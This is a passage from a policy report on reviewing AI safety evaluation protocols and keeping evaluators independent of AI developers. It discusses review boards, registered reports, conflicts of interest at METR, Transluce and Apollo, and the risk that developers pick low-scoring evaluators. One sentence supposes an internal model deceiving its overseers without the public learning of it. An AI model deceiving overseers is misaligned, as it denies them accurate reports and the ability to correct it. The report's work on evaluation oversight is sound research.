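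The Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes paid annotators from human subjects, but other researchers want annotators to have similar protections, partly because the work can expose them to disturbing material (McKee, 2023, *Human Participants in AI Research*). McKee also used a language model to read every paper from recent meetings of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. About 9% had collected new data from people. Among these papers, 54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI reported independent ethical review. Some of the others may have had a review without mentioning it.

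Uplift studies have human subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public example in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Advarra, a commercial IRB, approved the protocol and every amendment.

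US law does not require independent review of every uplift study. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so a privately funded trial can fall outside it unless state law or the institution's own policy applies. Some computer-based studies might also qualify for an exemption. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered biology questions or did coding tasks, which carries much less physical risk than eight weeks in a laboratory.

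The trial by Hong and colleagues also shows that IRB approval leaves much unresolved. They planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its finding of no significant difference provides little evidence about moderate effects.

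A board of experts might not have caught this. The team had consulted experts and run pilots, and specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed separately predicted 12% and 27%, also far too high. But a statistician on a board could have asked what would happen if the forecasts were wrong. With the forecasters' own figures, the chance of detecting the difference drops from the planned 90% to around 70% or 75%. The obvious precaution would have been a main outcome that gave credit for partial progress. In an exploratory analysis, Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them.

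### What is known about IRB review

Nobody has shown how well IRBs protect people. Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of American IRBs in 2011 and found none that measured effectiveness. The studies did show that boards varied in how they interpreted the same regulations, how long they took and what they decided. The evidence has not improved much since. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* says that the system's burdens are well studied but its benefits hardly at all, partly because it is difficult to count harms that never happened. A 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, listed in the university's *Resources*, still calls in its title for action to "Examine Effectiveness".

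Lidz and colleagues observed 104 protocol reviews by 20 review board panels at ten large medical institutions, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but in half the reviews nobody compared the study's risks with its benefits. Members may have weighed these privately before the meeting. Still, the pattern looks like box-ticking, since anyone can mark up a consent form, while judging whether the knowledge justifies the risk takes expertise and invites argument.

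Boards vary in how far they examine the science. Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024), in *Flying Blind*, checked whether the written procedures of American IRBs tell members how to assess scientific merit, because earlier research suggested that many boards did not do so systematically. A Thai committee was more active, at least on technical points. According to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, it commented on the methods of over 90% of clinical studies and on the sample size of about half. It refused only 2%. Review can still be useful when few studies are refused, since most of the benefit may come from revisions. Testing this would require comparing protocols before and after review.

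Studies that sent one protocol to many review boards found different levels of agreement. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports that 47 of 62 hospital sites in lower- and middle-income countries required full board review of the same international clinical study, and 16 of 60 required participants' consent. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, all 14 hospitals approved a standard protocol without changes, 13 of them after reviewing it independently. Perhaps the protocol was good and the risk low, but 14 inattentive boards would have produced the same result, so agreement between boards is weak evidence that any of them reviewed the protocol carefully.

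Repeated review also causes delay. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, single out multi-centre studies as the case where review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome. The revised Common Rule now requires most federally funded multi-centre studies in the US to use a single IRB. AI evaluators should use a single board from the start. If three government institutes want to run the same test on the same model, one board should review the protocol and the others should accept its decision.

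### Boards that already review AI research

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) board examines the harms to society that an IRB must leave aside. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR* how they made completing this review a condition of receiving funds from a large AI grant programme at the university. Applicants must submit a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how its design reduces them. At least two panel members from different fields read each statement. The board can recommend against a grant, but the programme makes the final decision.

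In its first year, the board reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 teams to respond to its concerns and eventually supported all of them. Some of the concessions were modest. One team was developing a stress sensor for workplaces, and the board worried that employers and governments would use it for surveillance. The team promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in its papers, and the board accepted that after some discussion.

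Afterwards, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 smaller projects, and researchers from 23 projects replied. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their design. If it influenced none of the 12 projects that did not reply, the share falls below 40%. A few researchers had applied to this programme because it included ethics review, so the group was probably more receptive than most. Nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name something specific they had changed.

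The panel's written comments are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. On 26 of the 35 projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. If anything, a self-selected group of conscientious applicants would have left fewer gaps to find. So the review itself added something, although the count does not measure how serious the missing risks were. Some of the benefit came before any review. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology to avoid looking foolish in front of the panel.

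Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the board had handled over 160 proposals by November 2024. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, one of the board's founders, called making the process scalable the biggest challenge. The process also does not provide the review of methods that AI safety evaluations need. The grant programme had already reviewed methods and scientific merit, and panel members raised only two points about either across the 35 smaller projects.

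Conference reviewers act much later, when they can block publication but not the study. NeurIPS began asking for broader impact statements in 2020. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 technically strong papers went to the conference's ethics advisers that year. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the impact section or removed problematic data. In 2021 it rejected one paper on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

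Companies have their own review bodies and decide what powers to give them. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review programme in 2013 that considers effects on communities as well as individuals. Google DeepMind has a committee for studies of human behaviour that does much the same work as an IRB. Other bodies make decisions about products. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Such a committee can stop a launch because of evaluation results, but by then it is too late to fix the tests that produced them.

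### What registered reports add

AI evaluations lack independent review before testing, and the closest example of it is the registered report. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Reviewers ask for changes, and if they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan and draw reasonable conclusions. Reviewers check this when the study is finished.

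In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The figure was still only 50% among the 30 registered reports that were not replications, so replications of findings that researchers already doubted can't explain the whole gap. Researchers might also choose the format for riskier ideas.

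A little arithmetic helps to separate the researchers' choice of topic from the effect of the format. Suppose a share *t* of hypotheses is true, studies detect a true effect 90% of the time, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive anyway. If researchers published everything, the share of positive results would be

0.90 × *t* + 0.05 × (1 − *t*).

Even if every hypothesis were true, the formula would give only 90% positive results, and ordinary studies are usually less sensitive than it assumes. The choice of topics therefore can't explain a rate of 96%, which almost certainly means that negative results went unpublished or that researchers found a way to make them positive. The 44% for registered reports fits the formula if about 46% of the hypotheses were true, so the choice of topics may well matter there. The format probably reduces bias, but by less than the whole gap between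 96% and 44%.

In 2021, Soderberg and colleagues had 353 researchers rate the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. The registered reports scored higher on every criterion. The difference was about one point for the rigour of the methods and analysis, on a scale from −4 to +4, but too small to distinguish from chance for novelty and creativity. However, careful researchers may be more likely to choose registered reports. Journals also reject some plans, so the published reports would look better than average even if reviewers had improved none of them.

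That last effect is of little use to an AI institute. A journal can raise its standard by rejecting weak plans, but an institute that rejects one still needs to know whether the model is dangerous, so its reviewers have to improve the plan. These two studies also don't show which part of the format accounts for its effects. The promise to publish removes a reason to hunt for positive results, while the early review catches design errors. An AI board could supply the review, but the developer or evaluator would have to make the promise to publish separately.

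### A quality review board for AI safety evaluations

A quality review board would judge whether a protocol can answer its question. It needs some source of authority, which for the Stanford board is its grant money. The simplest source would be a rule, in a developer's safety policy or in law, that an evaluation counts towards a release decision only if the board has approved its protocol.

The board should not be able to forbid a test. An IRB can safely delay a study because waiting does not harm the participants. If a board delays an AI safety evaluation, the developer may release the model before the evaluation is done. When the board misses its deadline, the team should therefore go ahead and label the study "not reviewed", so that a developer cannot benefit from the delay.

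Five voting members would provide most of the expertise needed: a statistician, someone experienced in elicitation, a specialist in the danger under study, an expert in measurement, and someone who has to act on evaluation results, such as a government official. Conflict-of-interest rules would exclude anyone with a stake in the model, which may leave very few qualified people in a narrow field like virology. IRBs fill gaps in expertise by inviting specialists who don't vote, and Stanford HAI recommended recruiting extra reviewers for individual proposals. Several institutes could also share one pool of reviewers.

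The team would submit its protocol, its pilot results, the terms on which the developer grants access, and two draft conclusions, one for a high score and one for a low score. The board would then ask:

- Which decision depends on the result, and what score would change it?
- Are the tasks close enough to the real danger to support either draft conclusion?
- How will the team show that a low score reflects the model and not weak elicitation?
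- How likely is the test to miss a model that is over the limit, or to flag one that is under it?
- Can the team carry out the plan with the access it has?

For trials with people, the board could borrow from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines and suggests that reviewers use them as a rubric. Its most practical idea is a template for the main claim, with blanks for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. If the team cannot fill in the blanks, it is probably planning to claim too much. The guidelines have not yet been piloted or systematically reviewed by other researchers, and one of them, a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, needs care in safety work. To keep the same sensitivity at that threshold, the virus trial would have needed about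 130 people in each group instead of 75. A team that kept to 75 would be more likely to miss a real danger, which is usually a worse mistake in a safety study than a false alarm.

Forms like these encourage box-ticking. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when applying for a grant. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, none mentioned future effects on society, and some said later that they had felt out of their depth. Applicants to Stanford's board named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the board began to ask which design decisions would reduce it. An AI board should likewise ask for numbers and pilot data instead of assurances. It should also publish the most serious weakness left in each protocol it approves, because reviewers would find that weakness hard to identify without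 reading the protocol.

To keep delay down, the amount of review would depend on how new the test is and how much rests on it. Ethics committees already sort research in this way, though they draw the lines in different places. In a comparison of Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Netherlands, *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews* found that all four exempt work on existing data that identifies nobody, while only one exempts any randomised trials. For AI evaluations, reasonable levels and time limits might be:

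| Kind of test | Who reads the protocol | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved test repeated on a new model | The chair reads a short supplement | 2 working days |
| Approved test with new tools, tasks or grading | One specialist member | 5 working days |
| New test, or any test that could settle a release decision alone | The full board | 10 working days |
| Urgent test after an incident | One member on call, then the full board afterwards | Same day |

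The top row amounts to standing approval. Most evaluations would probably fall there, since developers run many of the same tests on each new model. This approval should lapse after a year, or sooner if models begin to solve nearly every task, because the test then no longer distinguishes capable models from very capable ones.

The board could approve a protocol, approve it with conditions, return it for changes or decline to endorse it. A single reviewer, as in an IRB's expedited review, could do any of these except decline. A team that disagreed could reply in writing and then ask three people from the pool who had not seen the protocol to decide within five working days. If the team lost, it could still run the test as long as it published the board's objection with the results. There is a precedent from the 2015 SIGCOMM computer networking conference, which accepted a paper on internet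 censorship whose experiments used people's browsers without their consent. The programme committee printed a statement of its ethical concerns at the top of the paper.

Some protocols contain details that could help an attacker. The team would put these in a sealed annex, and two reviewers with suitable clearance would read it on the evaluator's own computers and tell the other reviewers whether the tasks match the description in the open part of the protocol. A different group should decide what is safe to publish, because a review board with that power might come under pressure to suppress unwelcome results. In the virus trial, one advisory board of security and virology experts both commented on the design and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on it, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers. Hong and colleagues say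 that the funders had no authority over the design, and nothing suggests that they interfered, but having a separate group authorise publication would have avoided the question.

Nobody has tested a board like this. An institute could do so with fairly little effort by occasionally slipping in a protocol with planted faults and counting how many the board finds. Sending some protocols to two panels would show how often the panels disagree.

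### Model A goes before the board

Suppose the developer of Model A has promised extra safeguards if the model can solve at least 25% of the break-in exercises. The evaluator plans to tune its prompts on 38 of its 50 exercises, report the score on the other 12, and count an exercise as solved if at least six of ten attempts succeed. This is a new test that could settle a release decision, so the full board reviews the protocol.

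The statistician objects that 12 exercises are too few. If Model A can solve 35% of exercises like these, it will solve two or fewer of the 12 about 15% of the time, and the developer will wrongly conclude that it is under the limit. If it can solve only 15%, it will reach the limit by luck about 26% of the time. With 100 fresh exercises, each error would happen about 1% of the time or less. But writing 100 exercises would take six weeks, and the developer plans to release the model in four. They settle on 60 new exercises for the test and use all 50 old ones for tuning. This leaves about a 4% chance of missing a model that can solve 35%.

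The elicitation specialist notices that one engineer has two days to find a good prompt. The board asks that a second engineer, who has not seen the first one's work, spend another day on the tuning exercises. If the second engineer raises the score by more than five points, the search should continue. The team must also run an older model with a known score on similar exercises. If that model scores unexpectedly low, something is probably wrong with the set-up, and a low score for Model A would not be evidence of low ability.

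The measurement expert then reviews the draft conclusions. The draft conclusion for a high score is "Model A can break into company networks", but nobody is defending the practice machines. The team has no time to build a defended network, so it changes the conclusion to "Model A can break into undefended test machines of moderate difficulty". The draft conclusion for a low score needs fewer changes. A model that fails on undefended machines would probably do no better against a defended network, provided that the exercises are not unusually hard puzzles and the elicitation was good.

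Six of the new exercises use a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. These go into the sealed annex, and two members read them at the evaluator's office. The board sends its comments on the sixth working day, receives a revised protocol on the ninth and approves it on the tenth. As conditions of approval, the report must give the 4% chance of a miss next to the score, and the evaluator must publish the result whether it is above or below 25%. When Model B arrives three months later, the team submits a two-page supplement with the new model's version and settings, and the chair has two days to check it.

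## Keeping evaluators and reviewers independent of developers

Conflict-of-interest rules kept people with a stake in Model A off its review board, but the evaluator was not independent of the developer. It needed the developer's permission to test Model A and will need it again for Model B, so even an honest evaluator has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

### How a developer can influence a finding

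Payment is the most familiar way for an evaluator to become dependent on a developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors money or credits for using its models, and that payment never depends on the results. This condition rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator that earned half its income from one developer would still want to keep that developer as a customer.

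METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which the companies sell the use of their models. In a hostile newsletter article, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that these tokens are worth millions of dollars and amount to payment. The objection has little force when the tokens only cover the cost of testing the developer's own model, but more when they pay for work the evaluator would otherwise have to fund itself. Publishing the tokens' value and how they were used would let readers judge how far the objection applies.

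Access probably matters more than money, because an evaluator who can't get the next model before release has nothing to evaluate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A developer can give more of any of these to evaluators it likes, which puts pressure on them even if it never cuts anyone off. An evaluator's staff may also be cautious because they hope to work for the developer one day, or own shares in it that would fall if a bad finding delayed a release.

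A developer may also have a say in the published text. OpenAI's 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts, which required assessors to submit publications for "review and approval in writing". The company said it checked the publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the excerpted clauses, the contract's terms were also confidential, so an assessor bound by them would have needed permission to tell readers about the approval clause. Monsanto's manager had to ask for a change of wording in 1975, whereas a developer with a right of approval can withhold it until the draft is acceptable to the developer.

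The developer usually decides whether testing happens and who does it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when they are appropriate.

### What drug research shows about sponsorship

Nobody has measured how much these pressures distort AI safety evaluations. The best-measured parallel is in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies reported favourable efficacy results, about 64% of the manufacturer-sponsored studies would. Manufacturer-sponsored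 studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and non-sponsored studies in how well they randomised patients, concealed the allocation or followed patients up. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, but their conclusions matched their results less often. An inspector checking records and procedures would therefore have missed much of the bias, which probably came from the choice of question, comparison treatment and wording.

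One weakness of the review is that companies may sponsor trials of drugs that are more likely to work. Trials that compare two rival drugs can test this explanation. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) looked at company-sponsored comparisons of newer antipsychotics and found that 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. Good judgement about which drugs to test can't explain why each drug tends to win when its own maker pays for the trial. Heres and colleagues identified doses, the choice of patients, statistics and the wording of the findings as possible sources of bias.

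Those have close equivalents in AI evaluations, namely elicitation effort, the choice of tasks, scoring rules and draft conclusions. But the figure of 1.27 should not be applied to AI. The bias could be larger there, because a developer that wants a low score can get one by putting little effort into elicitation. It could also be smaller, since many AI evaluators take no fee and build their reputations by finding problems. The Cochrane review is little help on harms, the medical finding closest to a safety evaluation. Sponsored studies reported favourable harms results 1.37 times as often, but with only four papers the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

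### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that work on independent AI evaluation. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to the lab's *Governance*. On 4 December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, were early adopters.

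Clause 2.2, on control, reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the developer. As worded, the clause bars the developer from running the evaluator or controlling its finances, but paying the evaluator an ordinary fee would not breach it.

Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Item 3 covers shareholdings, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator. Item 5 covers whether staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors.

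The standard also expects evaluators to obtain sufficient access and resources. SecureBio says it meets this by testing pre-release versions as close as possible to the released product, with the same tools and reasoning settings. This is sensible, but safety filters may hide what the model could do without them, so a careful evaluator would also ask for a version with the filters off.

Where developers keep powers over publication, adopters have used disclosure to compensate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, is an example. The table combines that report's account of redactions with details from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and the checklist answer on employment.

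| Subject | What readers learn about METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Staff and time | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis |
| Access | About 15 staff interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use |
| Staff also working for the developer or a competitor | "No" |
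| Other ties | One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
| Publication | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could reveal that it had, and whether findings depended on it |
| Effect of redactions | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, so readers know them but cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. Disclosing the redactions is much better than hiding them, which would have made the remaining evidence look complete.

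METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic held redaction rights over that review too. This is some evidence that METR can publish findings that don't suit Anthropic, but one disagreement doesn't show what an evaluator would do if a finding threatened a major release.

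### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that such evaluators are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the money and staff that move between AI companies, charities and members of the Forum. People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. Five days later, on 3 December, Bak-Coleman published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which searches the standard for loopholes.

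The clearest gap is the lack of a look-back period. The word "simultaneously" in item 5 excludes a job that ended last month, a finished consulting contract and a pending job offer. The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's examples include the METR evaluator in job talks with Anthropic and a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report evaluating OpenAI. The general duty in clause 2.4 arguably covers both. METR seems to have complied with it in the first case, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. But people overlook general duties more easily than specific questions, and adding "or in the past four years, or in talks about a job" to item 5 would be easy.

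Bak-Coleman is also right that clause 2.2 mentions only control by the developer under evaluation. Anthropic could in principle control a company that evaluates OpenAI, as long as the evaluator disclosed the stake. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman accepts that no public information shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or even still holds the shares. OpenAI may also have some influence over Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

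The third complaint concerns family, friends and colleagues. On relatives, AEF-1 appears to focus on shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a man evaluates his sister's AI company after giving her his own shares, and their father funds both organisations. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this, although the general duty should. Real ties are usually looser. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Such a statement alerts readers to the ties, but they can't tell from it whether the people on a particular assessment were affected. The field is so small that banning friendships would leave few evaluators, but a rule keeping partners, former partners and siblings of a developer's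 staff off its assessments would be easy to follow.

The criticism about future access is the hardest to answer. A developer can decline to invite an evaluator back, and disclosing that possibility does not remove it. For example, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the two organisations intend to follow a six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access on terms they have not yet settled. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften the first report, but readers have to trust that it won't.

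Bak-Coleman's last complaint is that evaluators' donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Gyges gives the example of METR, whose recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose own main funders are investors in Anthropic, had financed that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. It is hard to predict how such a donor would affect an evaluator, because someone worried enough about AI to fund its evaluators may welcome bad news about a company even if they own shares in it. Clause 2.4 could cover a large donor's stake if an evaluator read "potential conflicts" broadly, but a direct question about major donors' shareholdings would remove the doubt.

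For its own stricter test, METR asks staff to write down every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman quotes this test to criticize METR, but it would also make a good amendment to AEF-1 because it has no time limit and covers donors and relatives.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September that predates both posts, cites the AEF-1 standard as one example of suitable terms and says that "far more work will be necessary".

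### Evaluators inside the company

The letter followed promises by several AI companies to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. It set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on the findings.
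2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions are limited in time and to listed grounds such as security and privacy, and evaluators can speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding would survive such findings.
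5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with employees.

The first condition is broader than clause 2.2 of AEF-1 because it rules out control by any frontier AI company, including a competitor. It is less clear whether a minority stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire counts as ownership. Only the fourth condition directly addresses the fear of losing future work, but the letter does not say who would provide the secure funding.

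Anthropic adopted similar principles in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), which says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also announced employee-like access for a METR team and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Accenture had entered a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Anthropic's criteria may allow this partnership, since a firm of Accenture's size hardly depends on one partner, but the Forum's condition against other significant business does not seem to.

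OpenAI's pilot followed on 16 November, when the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. An important improvement on the 2025 contracts is that assessors can describe the conditions they work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of Apollo's agreement, which puts six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

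OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this at least lets readers see whether a developer repeatedly refuses an evaluator's requests.

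Two restrictions could keep an important finding from the public. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if a model deceived its overseers and OpenAI never released it, the public might not hear about the deception. Transluce would report the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which then has to act on them. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

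Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but thought it fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

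Full access would put evaluators' independence at risk, because evaluators who spend months in a company's offices make friends there, and some will want to work there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors work inside power plants, limits them to seven years at one site. AI moves faster, so an embedded evaluator might rotate after a year and agree not to work for the developer for some time afterwards. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include cooling-off periods.

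### Who picks and pays the evaluator

In all these arrangements the developer still chooses its evaluator, which can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose Model A's true success rate is 27%, just above the 25% limit that triggers extra safeguards. Five evaluators would get scores that vary around 27% with a standard deviation of 5 points, because some are better at elicitation than others. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, an evaluator picked at random would put Model A under the limit about 34% of the time. A developer able to pick the lowest scorer would get under it about 88% of the time. Real developers can only guess from past reports who will score low, so their chance lies between these two figures. Averaging all five scores would reduce the chance to about 19%, which is a good argument for the Forum's second condition.

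The European Union is starting with who may carry out evaluations. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and the accompanying Code of Practice calls for independent outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the EU's AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

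Scoring would stop a developer from hiring a sympathetic but unqualified evaluator. However, a strict scoring system in a small field might also lead to fewer outside evaluations, because the Code excuses a developer that has searched early and failed to find a qualified independent evaluator. A high score also doesn't guarantee an evaluator access. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice.

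The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes further and proposes to stop developers from choosing their auditors. A US federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits, and pay them with fees from companies that opt in. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* makes a similar case for trusted outside institutions, modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

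Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually good evidence for neutral assignment. Industrial plants there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants in the group cut their pollution.

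The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much neutral assignment achieved alone. It is also easier to repeat checks on chimney smoke than on an AI model that only the developer can provide. Still, AI evaluators should copy the whole package, and the clearinghouse could pay a second team to repeat a random sample of evaluations.

| Route of influence | Forum's September conditions | OpenAI's pilot | EU scoring of evaluators | US clearinghouse |
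|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bar payment tied to findings and other significant business | Transluce takes no fee | Scores financial independence | Finances auditors from industry fees |
| Future access | Ask for protection from retaliation | Still open | Still open | Narrowed, but companies can leave |
| Job prospects | Require disclosure and mitigation | Cooling-off periods | Depends on the final criteria | Depends on accreditation rules |
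| Shareholdings | Bar ownership by frontier AI companies | Conflict disclosures | Scores financial independence | Depends on accreditation rules |
| Editing rights | Limit the grounds and time for redaction | Assessors can say how redactions affected conclusions | Partly, if scored as managerial influence | Needs separate rules |
| Choice of evaluator | Several evaluators, whom the developer picks | OpenAI picks | Narrows the choice | Closed |

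The clearinghouse has the most to offer on how evaluators are paid and chosen, but its opt-in design is a serious weakness. A developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the scheme, and those with something to hide would be the most likely to do so. Gujarat's plants could not leave, because the state required the audits. A voluntary scheme could come close to that requirement by having companies commit for several years at a time and publishing the name of any that leaves. Evaluators would then be guaranteed a place in the next test, whatever they found in the last one.

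## Recording a test run so that others can reconstruct it

A second team checking the evaluation of Model A would need to know the score, what the model received, what it did and how the grader judged the result. Drug regulators established long ago what a laboratory must record to make such a check possible, and most of their rules apply to AI with little change.

### Raw data and the ALCOA+ attributes

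FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023) defines raw data as records that result from the "original observations and activities" of a study and are needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study's report. These can include worksheets, notes, readings from automated instruments, and word-for-word tape transcripts that someone has dated and signed as accurate.

The second condition has more consequences for AI. Model A's answers are clearly original observations, but nobody can reconstruct the score from them without the grading program and its settings, so the evaluator has to keep those too.

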